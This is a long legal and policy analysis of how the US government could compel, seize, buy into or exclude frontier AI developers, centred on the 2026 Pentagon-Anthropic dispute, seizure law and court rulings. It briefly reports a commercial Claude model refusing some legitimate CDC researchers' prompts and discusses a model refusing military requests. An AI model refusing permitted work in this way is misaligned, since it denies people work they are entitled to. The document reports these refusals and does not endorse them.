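The bill would also let the government buy shares in a company under Title III, but its total holding would have to stay below 15 percent. The government could buy shares only if the company could not raise more money from private investors on reasonable terms, and it would have to try to sell them as soon as commercially feasible. The leading AI developers raise billions of dollars privately, so they would rarely qualify, and the bill would not help a president who wanted to nationalize one of them.

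The House Financial Services Committee approved the DPA rewrite by 41 votes to none in March, according to *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a page on the unofficial tracker wtfvote.us. An amended version has been waiting for a vote in the full House since April. In June the House Rules Committee (2026) received a proposal to attach the rewrite to the annual defense bill. The defense bill was still unfinished in mid-November, when Defense Daily's *Kaine* quoted Senator Tim Kaine as expecting Congress to settle it together with defense spending. The rewrite could still become law as part of the defense bill, but otherwise it expires when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

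Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, proposed an amendment to the bill that would have barred federal agencies from retaliating against suppliers of AI and other emerging technology, such as a developer that insists on limits to military use. Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026) reported that the committee rejected it along party lines. The bill's Republican sponsor, Warren Davidson, called the amendment "out of place" in a law that usually has bipartisan support, and said that Congress had not yet worked out what to do about AI.

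## The steel seizure case of 1952 and the limits on taking over a company

A president who wanted more than a priority order can deliver might try to take over an AI company, but would very probably need Congress to authorize it. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman after he seized most of the country's steel mills without that authority. Two laws still let a president seize factories in some circumstances, but they are a poor fit for a company whose main assets are model weights and staff. The government would also have to pay for the company, and Anthropic alone would cost about $1.75 trillion at its November 2026 share price. Officials have lately shown more interest in owning small stakes in AI companies, which costs less and gives the government much less control.

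### Truman's order

In late 1951, during the Korean War, steelworkers and their employers failed to agree on a new contract. The union eventually called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April 1952. Nearly every weapon contained steel, so President Truman thought a stoppage would endanger national defense. A few hours before the deadline, he signed Executive Order 10340, which directed the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the mills and keep them running.

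Little changed inside the mills. According to the text of the case on FindLaw, Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as operating managers for the government. The order let the companies keep paying dividends, but Sawyer could set wages and working conditions. If the government seized an AI company, its engineers might likewise stay in their jobs while a cabinet secretary decided which customers they served.

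Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and again 12 days later, and Congress did nothing. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge blocked the seizure on 30 April, an appeals court suspended his order the same day, and the Supreme Court heard the case on 12 May. It ruled for the companies, six to three, on 2 June.

The dispute took less than eight weeks, which is very fast for a constitutional case but might still be too slow for one over a superhuman AI. The steel companies got their mills back, whereas officials who seized an AI company could copy the weights on the first day. A court could order them to delete the copies but would have trouble checking that they had.

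### Why the Supreme Court ruled against him

Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, held that Truman's authority had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and found it in neither. Two statutes, including the DPA, allowed seizures, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions and called the DPA's procedure "much too cumbersome". In 1947, Congress had also rejected a proposal to let the government seize businesses in labour disputes.

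The government argued that Truman could seize the steel mills as commander in chief. Black replied that the broad powers courts had allowed military commanders near the fighting did not extend to taking private property at home to keep production going. He called that "a job for the Nation's lawmakers".

An AI company could use this ruling against a president but not against Congress. In FindLaw's text of the ruling, Justice Black lists Congress's power to authorize the taking of private property among several powers that were "beyond question".

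### Jackson's three categories

Lawyers now rely less on Black's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* calls it the "gold standard" for analysing executive power. The Center has reason to favour Jackson, but the Supreme Court has also used his framework repeatedly.

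Jackson argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action and weakest when he acts against Congress's wishes. He called the middle ground, where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, a "zone of twilight". He put the steel seizure in the weakest category because Congress had set out other ways to obtain property and Truman had ignored them.

Suppose OpenAI finishes training a superhuman AI, and the president orders officials to seize its offices, computers and weights.

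If Congress had passed a law allowing the government to seize such models, the president would be in the strongest category. OpenAI could demand compensation and argue that the law violated another part of the Constitution, such as the First Amendment, but it would probably still lose control of the model.

If Congress had passed no such law, the government would claim to be in the zone of twilight. Its lawyers would argue that Congress never thought about superhuman AI, so the president may act in an emergency until it does. Jackson wrote that results in this zone tend to depend on "the imperatives of events". If a foreign state were days away from stealing the weights, judges might well hesitate to interfere. Justice Tom Clark, who voted against Truman, also thought a president could act alone in a grave emergency if Congress had set no procedure for it. So four justices, Clark and the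 three dissenters, were open to some emergency power. In 1981 the Court upheld a presidential agreement that suspended Americans' claims against Iran, partly because Congress had long accepted similar agreements.

OpenAI would reply that Congress has already addressed the seizure of companies, by passing seizure laws with conditions attached and letting another one lapse. Jackson used the same reasoning against Truman, so OpenAI probably has the better argument, which would put the president in the weakest of Jackson's categories of presidential power.

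The president's power would certainly be at its weakest if Congress had banned such seizures or voted one down. A bill that died without a vote would count for much less. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which asks officials to draft options for nationalization, will lapse in January 2027 if Congress does not act on it, but thousands of bills lapse every two years without anyone voting against them.

The government's best answer to Justice Jackson's concurrence would be to argue that the model is a weapon. Jackson was willing to give a president wide latitude over military force "turned against the outside world", and a superhuman AI might be able to attack foreign computer networks. But steel went into almost every weapon in 1952, and Jackson still voted against Truman's seizure of the mills.

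These limits don't help a company that doesn't sue. If the public approved of a seizure and the company negotiated instead of suing, the seizure might stand even if it was unlawful. Jackson also warned that only Congress "can prevent power from slipping through its fingers".

### The seizure laws that remain

The table covers the DPA power that Truman declined to use and the two general seizure laws still in force.

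| Law | When the president may use it | What the government may take |
|---|---|---|
| Title II of the DPA (lapsed in 1953) | He needs property for national defense immediately and cannot get it on fair terms in any other way | Equipment, supplies, materials and facilities |
| 50 U.S.C. 3816, from 1948 | A company refuses or fails to fill an order for goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces | The company's "plant, mine, or other facility", in return for rent |
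| 10 U.S.C. 4882 | In war, or when war is imminent, a company refuses an order for necessary products | A plant that can make arms or other necessary military supplies, in return for rent |

The lapsed power would have been the most useful for taking an AI system, because the government could have argued that model weights were "materials" and taken them directly. The surviving laws let the government take a company's production facilities.

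The 1948 law applies even in peacetime. But under the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry*, the president must notify the armed services committees of any order above $25 million and wait through 60 days of a congressional session, during which either chamber may block it. A 1983 Supreme Court ruling makes a one-chamber veto constitutionally doubtful, though the government would probably still have to wait. An order for a frontier model would almost certainly cost more than $25 million.

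The word "exclusively" is a bigger problem, because a model that also serves banks and drug makers is hard to describe as something Congress has authorized only for the armed forces. A special military version might qualify. The law covers "articles or materials" but does not mention services, so it fits a delivered copy of the weights better than hosted access.

Even a lawful seizure might not give the government much computing power, because AI developers rent so much of it. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments with partners including Amazon and Google. If Anthropic refused an order, the law would let the government take a facility "of such person", meaning Anthropic's. A data centre that belongs to Amazon doesn't clearly count, so the government might get Anthropic's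 offices but not the computers it rents.

The wartime law is broader. Under the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization*, the president can act through the head of any department without notifying Congress or waiting. He can order products that a company usually makes or is "capable" of making. This wording would help the government demand a retrained model, which is much harder under the DPA. The law doesn't define "imminent" war, and courts would probably be reluctant to second-guess a president who declared that war was near.

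The law's drafters were thinking about factories, though. The government would have to argue that a data centre "manufactures" a necessary supply when it runs a model that plans air strikes. A court might accept this during a major war, but that seems much less likely in peacetime, when the only threat is that China may train a better model.

Neither law lets the government keep a company's staff. The criminal penalties might be more effective than the seizure power, since a person who wilfully refuses an order under either law risks up to three years in prison. An executive might hand over the weights to avoid that, even if the company's lawyers thought the order was invalid.

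### What the government would have to pay for

The Fifth Amendment usually requires the government to pay the market value of what the owner lost. Courts don't increase that amount when the property proves very useful to the government, so Anthropic could not claim more on the grounds that its model had helped to win a war.

Owners may find it harder to get compensation if the seizure was illegal. In the steel case, the government argued that the companies did not need an injunction because they could claim full compensation later. Justice Black pointed out that earlier rulings cast doubt on whether owners could recover compensation when officials had taken property without legal authority. A company facing a legally doubtful seizure therefore has good reason to ask a court to stop it immediately. If Congress has clearly authorized the seizure, courts normally let it go ahead and leave the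 owner to sue for compensation.

Compensation for a temporary seizure can include more than rent. During the Second World War, the Army took over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years, and its regular customers went elsewhere. The Supreme Court held in 1949 that the government had to pay for the lost customers as well as rent. If the government held Anthropic for six months and its customers moved to Google, Anthropic could make a similar claim.

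The customers themselves would probably get no compensation. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output of plate, and a buyer sued because it had a valuable contract for some of that steel. The Court ruled in 1923 that the government had taken the steel and not the contract, so it owed the buyer nothing. A bank that lost access to a superhuman AI in this way would be in the same position.

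Forbidding something is also much cheaper for the government than taking it. In 1942 the government ordered gold mines to close to free their workers and equipment for the war effort, and the Supreme Court later held that the government did not have to compensate the owners. A president who only wanted to stop a company from selling its model would therefore have a financial reason to ban sales, if a statute allowed it.

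### Trade secrets, patents and copyrights

Even if the government took only a copy of the weights, the company could claim compensation, because the weights are probably a trade secret. They are valuable partly because competitors don't have them, and the company works hard to keep competitors from getting them.

The main precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, from 1984. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency its test data before it could sell pesticides, and a later law let the agency use the data to assess competitors' products and publish some of it. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, but that Monsanto's right to compensation depended on what the government had promised. The law guaranteed secrecy between 1972 and 1978, so Monsanto could make a claim for data it submitted in those years. It had no claim for data submitted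 after 1978, because it knew when it applied that the agency might use or publish the data.

Congress could require any company that wants to sell a frontier model to give the government the weights first. The government could then argue that companies accepted the condition by applying to sell. A developer could respond by citing a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that the government had taken raisin growers' property by making them hand over part of their crop as a condition of selling the rest. The Court reasoned that selling raisins is not a special privilege that the government grants. It contrasted raisins with dangerous pesticides, which a superhuman AI seems to resemble more closely.

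A different law, 28 U.S.C. 1498, covers patents and copyrights. If the government, or a contractor acting with the government's consent, uses a patented invention without permission, the owner can sue for reasonable compensation but can't get an injunction to stop the use. A similar rule applies to copyrighted works, including software.

Suppose the Department of Defense has a copy of an OpenAI model on its own secure computers and keeps running it after the contract ends. If OpenAI sued for infringement of its patents or its copyright in the code, section 1498 would limit the company to money. OpenAI might add claims for breach of contract and for taking its trade secrets, which the section does not cover. Whether copyright protects the weights is unsettled, because an automatic training process produces them and copyright protects human authorship.

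The department can do this only because it already has the file. Section 1498 does not require a company to deliver anything, so the government cannot use it to obtain a model that has never left the company's servers.

### The price of a whole company

Anthropic's first day on the stock market, 19 November 2026, shows how hard it would be to set a price. The company sold shares at $83, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion including employees' stock options and restricted shares, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The shares opened at $111.50, valuing the company at about $2 trillion. They closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which implies a value of about $1.75 trillion.

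Anthropic lost about $260 billion in value between its first trade and the close, roughly 60 times what federal agencies spend on AI research in a year. If the government had seized the company that day, the two sides could have disputed which hour's share price should determine the compensation. Even the closing value equals about a quarter of annual federal spending and is more than four times the $380 billion at which investors valued the company in February.

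The threat of a seizure would lower the price further. Courts generally ignore a fall in value caused by the government's own plan to take the property, but someone has to work out how much of the fall the plan caused. Anthropic's share price may already include some of this risk. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that the company told investors in its prospectus that government action could hurt its business and listed several examples from 2026.

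A secret breakthrough would make the share price nearly useless for setting compensation. If Anthropic had trained a superhuman AI and told nobody, investors would still price it as a company with ordinary frontier models. Anthropic would demand far more than its market value, and a court would have to estimate what buyers would pay for something nobody had ever sold.

### Buying a share instead

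A government that doesn't want to pay for a whole company can acquire part of one with the owners' agreement. The Trump administration has done this often. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes the figure of 41 from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets.

The largest stake is in Intel. In August 2025 Trump called for its chief executive to resign, and days later he announced that the government would get about 10 percent of the company. The Department of Commerce provided up to $8.9 billion, mostly from grants under the CHIPS Act. According to Lawfare, the department sped up the payments and released Intel from much of what it had promised in return. The government got no board seat or special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

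The CHIPS Act neither allows nor forbids the government to take shares in return for grants. The administration can cite a clause that lets the department make agreements on whatever terms it considers appropriate. Opponents can cite a 2022 amendment from Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren that would have required the department to take shares or similar rights, which the Senate never adopted. Lawfare concludes that the deal probably follows the letter of the law but departs from its spirit. That conclusion would not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, because the act pays for making chips, not training models.

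A controlling stake would be legally riskier. Under the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, an agency may acquire a corporation "to act as an agency" only if a law specifically authorizes it. The government can argue that its passive 10 percent stake in Intel does not make the company an arm of the state, but this would be harder to argue if it owned 60 percent of an AI lab and directed the lab's research.

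These limits matter only if somebody sues. A company that agreed to a deal, even under pressure, is unlikely to challenge it. A competitor or an unhappy shareholder might try, but would first have to convince a court that they had a right to sue.

The government has more influence over U.S. Steel, where it holds a "golden share" that lets it veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. A golden share in an AI company could include a veto over the release of new models, which would be far more useful to a government that wants the right to use them first than 10 percent of the ordinary shares. But the government got its share in U.S. Steel as a condition of approving a Japanese takeover, and an American AI company that isn't selling itself to a foreign buyer doesn't need that approval. Anthropic's investors include the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, but small passive stakes usually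 fall outside the government's review of foreign investment.

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee and now has a financial interest in some of the teams. This objection seems especially strong for AI developers, because officials who test a model for dangerous abilities would be deciding whether to delay a product their own government profits from. DeHaven also told CBS News that the administration had built its portfolio of company stakes without legislation, whereas Congress approved the bank rescues of 2008. Democrats have signalled that they will investigate the existing stakes once they control Congress.

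Public stakes in AI developers still have support in both parties. On 5 June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Under one proposal OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund, and Sanders wanted to go further. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that each leading AI company give up 5 percent.

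A donation would spare the government the cost of buying a stake. Ten percent of Anthropic would have cost about $175 billion at the first day's closing price, about twenty times what the government provided to Intel. The government also has little to offer Anthropic in exchange, since government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of the company's revenue, according to Mint.

Anthropic has chosen to keep control of its own version. In October it said that, if stockholders approved, it would put 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund inside the company, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. As of early December 2026, no leading AI developer appears to have given the US government any shares.

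## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026

In February 2026 the Department of Defense demanded the right to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. It threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act (DPA) if it refused, or to designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from certain defense procurement. Anthropic refused. The department does not appear to have invoked the DPA, but it designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. A court in California has struck down one of these designations, while a court in Washington has upheld the other, which is still in force as of early December 2026. Neither court decided whether the DPA could have forced Anthropic to supply Claude on the government's terms.

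### The "any lawful use" memorandum

Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treats these facts as undisputed and adds that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while both prohibitions were in place.

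In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted a clause making Claude available to it and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned this demand into general policy on 9 January 2026. In a memorandum, he told officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every department contract for AI services. Rozenshtein notes that they had 180 days to do so, a period that ended in early July. The memorandum bound only the department's staff, so a company could still refuse the clause and lose the business.

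The word "lawful" gives the government broad discretion because it covers anything the law does not forbid. For example, agencies can buy commercial records of where people's phones have been. A team of analysts might use these records to follow a few hundred people. A powerful model might use them to build a profile of every adult in the country, and the same law could allow both. Anthropic argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address".

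### From the ultimatum to the designation

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. Claude was then the only AI model in the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*. A defense official told Axios before the meeting that "we need them and we need them now".

Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the DPA to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

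At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of Defense. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred an aircraft manufacturer with military contracts from using Claude to answer customers' emails. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such a ban.

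OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours, which gave the department a possible replacement for Claude. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei called it "safety theater" in a message to Anthropic's staff.

The department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two procurement laws that define the risk differently. 10 U.S.C. 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, while 41 U.S.C. 4713 covers similar acts by "any person".

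The department was still negotiating in early March. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, signed a memorandum calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On 4 March he emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What each side argued

The government's main argument is that elected leaders and military commanders should decide how the country fights, because they answer to the public and the law already limits what they may do. In this view, a software supplier that adds its own limits has tried, in Hegseth's words, to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael also said that Anthropic had suggested at a meeting in December 2025 that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, the department had good reason to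 object, since an officer facing a missile attack has no time to call the company.

Anthropic replied that it accepted the department's authority over military decisions and had never objected to a particular operation. It said its testing showed Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On this view, Anthropic was only declining to sell a product for a use it considered unsafe, and the department could buy from someone else.

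The Pentagon and Anthropic still describe the limits differently. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that Anthropic's terms barred "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development". The court record supports Anthropic's narrower description, at least for the final negotiations, because only the two exclusions were still in dispute by then.

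### Claude without the contractual limits

Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act could have referred to either of two demands. According to the court record, Anthropic would have been ordered to provide Claude without the contractual restrictions. Axios reported that officials wanted to make Anthropic adapt the model itself, which could mean retraining it.

Removing the contractual limits would have required no engineering. Once a model has been delivered to the department's systems, Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, alter the model or switch it off. Only the contract prevented officials from using Claude for surveillance, and Anthropic might never have known if they had breached it.

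Under the DPA, the two sides would argue over whether those limits are part of the product. The government could point out that Anthropic had already written a looser policy for the department and offered to loosen it further, which suggests that the limits were only terms of sale.

Even then, Anthropic could refuse a priority order that departed from its regular terms, unless the Commerce Department overrode the refusal. The two limits had applied for about two years with the Pentagon's agreement, so they were well established for such a young industry. Anthropic could also object to an allocation order, since that power is mainly for shortages and the Pentagon never complained of a shortage of Claude.

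The government probably still has a slight advantage, because the act's wording on allocation is broad. A defense consultant quoted by Axios suggested that Anthropic could argue that Claude is custom software rather than a commercial product covered by the act. That argument seems weak, because the department routinely places priority orders for custom-built weapons.

### Retraining the model

Even a better contract might not have given the department everything it wanted, because a model's training can lead it to refuse requests. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. A military version might likewise refuse to choose targets, even if no written rule forbade it. To change that, someone would have to train the model further or train a new one.

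To compel this, the government would rely on the DPA's broad definition of services. It could also point to Claude Gov, the version Anthropic made for national security agencies, as proof that the company already adapts its models for government customers.

Anthropic would answer that Congress never clearly gave the president power to order new products, and that a retrained Claude would be a new product. The facts in the California case support this argument, because Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace the old one. Overall, Anthropic has the stronger case against forced retraining.

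### The comparison with the FBI and Apple

The closest precedent for forced retraining is the FBI's attempt to make Apple help it unlock iPhones. In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would disable security features on a phone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, so that the FBI could guess the passcode by trying every combination. Apple estimated the work would take six to ten people two to four weeks, and refused. The FBI found another way into the phone in March and dropped the case.

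In a drug case in New York, another magistrate judge rejected a similar request. He wrote that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". No appeals court ruled on either case, so neither decision binds other judges.

Both cases relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders they need to exercise their other powers. It does not mention compelling companies to make anything, so the government would have a stronger case under the DPA.

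Even so, Rozenshtein thinks judges may hesitate to make a company build something "fundamentally at odds with its own product". Anthropic's burden would also be much larger than Apple's. Apple would have had to write a small program for one phone, whereas Anthropic might have to train a large model that the military could use for years, in operations the company would never hear about.

### Whether training a model is a form of speech

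Forced retraining would also raise a First Amendment question. Anthropic decides how Claude should respond when someone asks it to help kill a person, and trains it accordingly. If that choice resembles a newspaper editor's decision about what to print, an order to train the opposite response would compel the company to express a view it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some of social media platforms' algorithmic choices are protected expression, but several justices questioned how far this principle extends.

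The government could answer with a 2006 case, *Rumsfeld v. FAIR*. Law schools that objected to the military's ban on openly gay service members wanted to keep its recruiters off campus. The Supreme Court held that Congress could require the schools to give recruiters equal access, because the law regulated the schools' conduct, not their speech. The government would argue that supplying a model to the military is also conduct, and that nobody would mistake Claude's answers on a secret military network for Anthropic's political opinions.

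Anthropic could reply that the recruiters brought their own message, whereas the company would have to write the new message itself. This reply is much stronger against an order to retrain than against one that only removes contractual limits, because limiting how a customer uses software looks more like conduct than speech.

If a court treated forced retraining as compelled speech, the government would probably have to show a compelling need that it could not meet in a less restrictive way. Hegseth's remark that he had many other suppliers would then weaken the government's case.

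### Whether the two threats contradict each other

Hegseth threatened both to use the DPA, which implied that the military needed Claude, and to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which implied that Claude endangered the military. Rozenshtein finds these positions hard to reconcile. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, took the DPA threat as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage.

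The government's best reply is that the threats were alternatives for two different situations, since Claude could be essential if its limits were removed and a risk if they stayed. For example, officers who rely on Claude to sort missile warnings would find it extremely valuable if it handled every warning. But if it might refuse one during an attack, they would be safer with a weaker model that always answers. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes a related argument, that a supplier's ability to withhold or restrict technology can create an operational risk "even without an intent to sabotage".

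This reply answers the charge if the risk is that Claude will be unreliable, but not if the risk is sabotage, as the government alleged in California. If officials believed that Anthropic would secretly corrupt its models, they would have been reckless to force the company to supply them. The reply also fits the retraining demand better than the demand to change the contract, because deleting a clause would not stop a model from refusing a request.

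### The California case

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because it had to challenge the two designations separately. On 26 March Judge Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under section 3252. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her as saying that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". Her order did not require the department to use Anthropic's products or prevent it from choosing another supplier.

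Lin made her final ruling on 27 August, mostly in Anthropic's favour. She held that section 3252 is about covert sabotage by an adversary, so it does not cover a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The government had dropped its earlier claim that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, and argued instead that the company might corrupt a future version. Lin found nothing to support this fear beyond officials' lack of "trust" in Anthropic.

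The department had also skipped required steps. The law requires the defense secretary to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, and Lin found no sign that Hegseth had done so. The department's own rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company.

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She relied partly on Hegseth's announcement, in which he accused the company of "a master class in arrogance", and on Michael's memorandum, in which he complained of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also held that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by acting against Anthropic without first giving it a chance to respond.

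Anthropic cited the steel seizure case to argue that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. Judge Lin held that the company had not shown this. She blocked agencies from carrying out the order because it was retaliation, so her ruling does not mean that a president can never give such an order.

### The Washington case

The case over section 4713 went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military technology during a war.

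On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that Hegseth's decision only had to be reasonable, and that the court should read unclear parts of the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority did not require hostile intent, since section 4713 refers to "any person", and wrote that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought section 4713 also requires malicious intent.

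The majority relied partly on the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and on evidence that Anthropic had questioned a military operation. Neither is strong evidence about Claude Gov, because the CDC was using the commercial version, and Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department the company did not object to the operation. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority also considered it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. That reasoning could apply to almost any AI developer.

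The two rulings on the definition of risk are compatible because they interpret different statutes. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the Washington court distinguished Lin's reasoning without rejecting it.

The rulings on free speech are much harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government punished Anthropic for criticising it, while the Washington majority found that the government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The evidence allows either reading, since Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal and a public criticism. Hegseth had tied his ultimatum to the contract term two days earlier, which supports the Washington court's reading. But a dispute over one term doesn't explain why he tried to stop every defense contractor from doing any business with the company, and Lin's explanation for that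 is more convincing.

### What is in force in December 2026

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Trump's order to agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | The California court has blocked the agencies that acted on it |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | The California court has struck it down |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | The California court has struck it down |
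| Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | In force |
| Order under the DPA | Apparently never issued |

The surviving designation lets the department exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts and subcontracts. A company that writes targeting software for the Army may have to remove Claude from it, but can keep using Claude for its civilian customers. According to Mondaq, a contractor does not have to remove Claude until a contracting officer instructs it to in writing.

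Either ruling could still change. *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the government planned to appeal the California judgment. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed similar rulings before. The court appears not to have ruled on the request by early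 December.

Parts of the government have kept working with Anthropic. In April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency began using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Michael said in November that the Department of Defense was not using Claude for "war activities".

The courts never ruled on the DPA because the government never issued an order under it. If it did, Charlie Bullock, the lawyer Rozenshtein cites, expects that Anthropic would comply under protest to avoid criminal penalties and immediately ask a court to block the order. The legality of both demands would then be an open question.

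The Washington ruling gives the government a stronger threat in negotiations, but no right to the model. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and it still did not give in. A company with a superhuman AI and many private customers might find it even easier to refuse.

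## The Fable 5 directive and government access before release

In June 2026 the US government arranged to see new frontier models before their release and showed that it could take one off the market. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let officials examine their most capable models early. Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from foreigners, and Anthropic switched them off worldwide for 18 days. Neither measure gives the government a right to use a model for its own work or a share in its ownership. Early access is legally voluntary, but a leading developer would now take a serious risk by refusing a request to hold back a model.

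### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. Much of the order concerns the security of government networks. It also creates a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

The part on frontier models, as published in the Federal Register, begins by giving several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified test of a model's cyber abilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, makes that determination after consulting other officials.

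A developer cannot run a classified test on its own. The law firm Latham & Watkins concludes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* that developers of models with strong cyber abilities should expect to approach the government to find out whether the order covers them. Just finding out therefore requires a company to talk to officials before release.

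Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Those partners may get the model well before the public does, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before release. If a developer planned to give a model to a few banks and power companies on 1 March 2027 and to everyone else on 1 April, officials could start testing on 30 January, two months before the public release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offered one week would still comply with the order.

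This access comes with conditions on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use, which the order leaves to the framework. An agency that receives a model to test for hacking skills can't assume it may also use the model to plan an operation.

The government and the developer also choose the trusted partners together. The order doesn't specify who decides if they disagree. Elsewhere it lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that may need such models to defend themselves. The choice of partners determines which of them can repair their systems first. Early users of a more capable model might gain much more.

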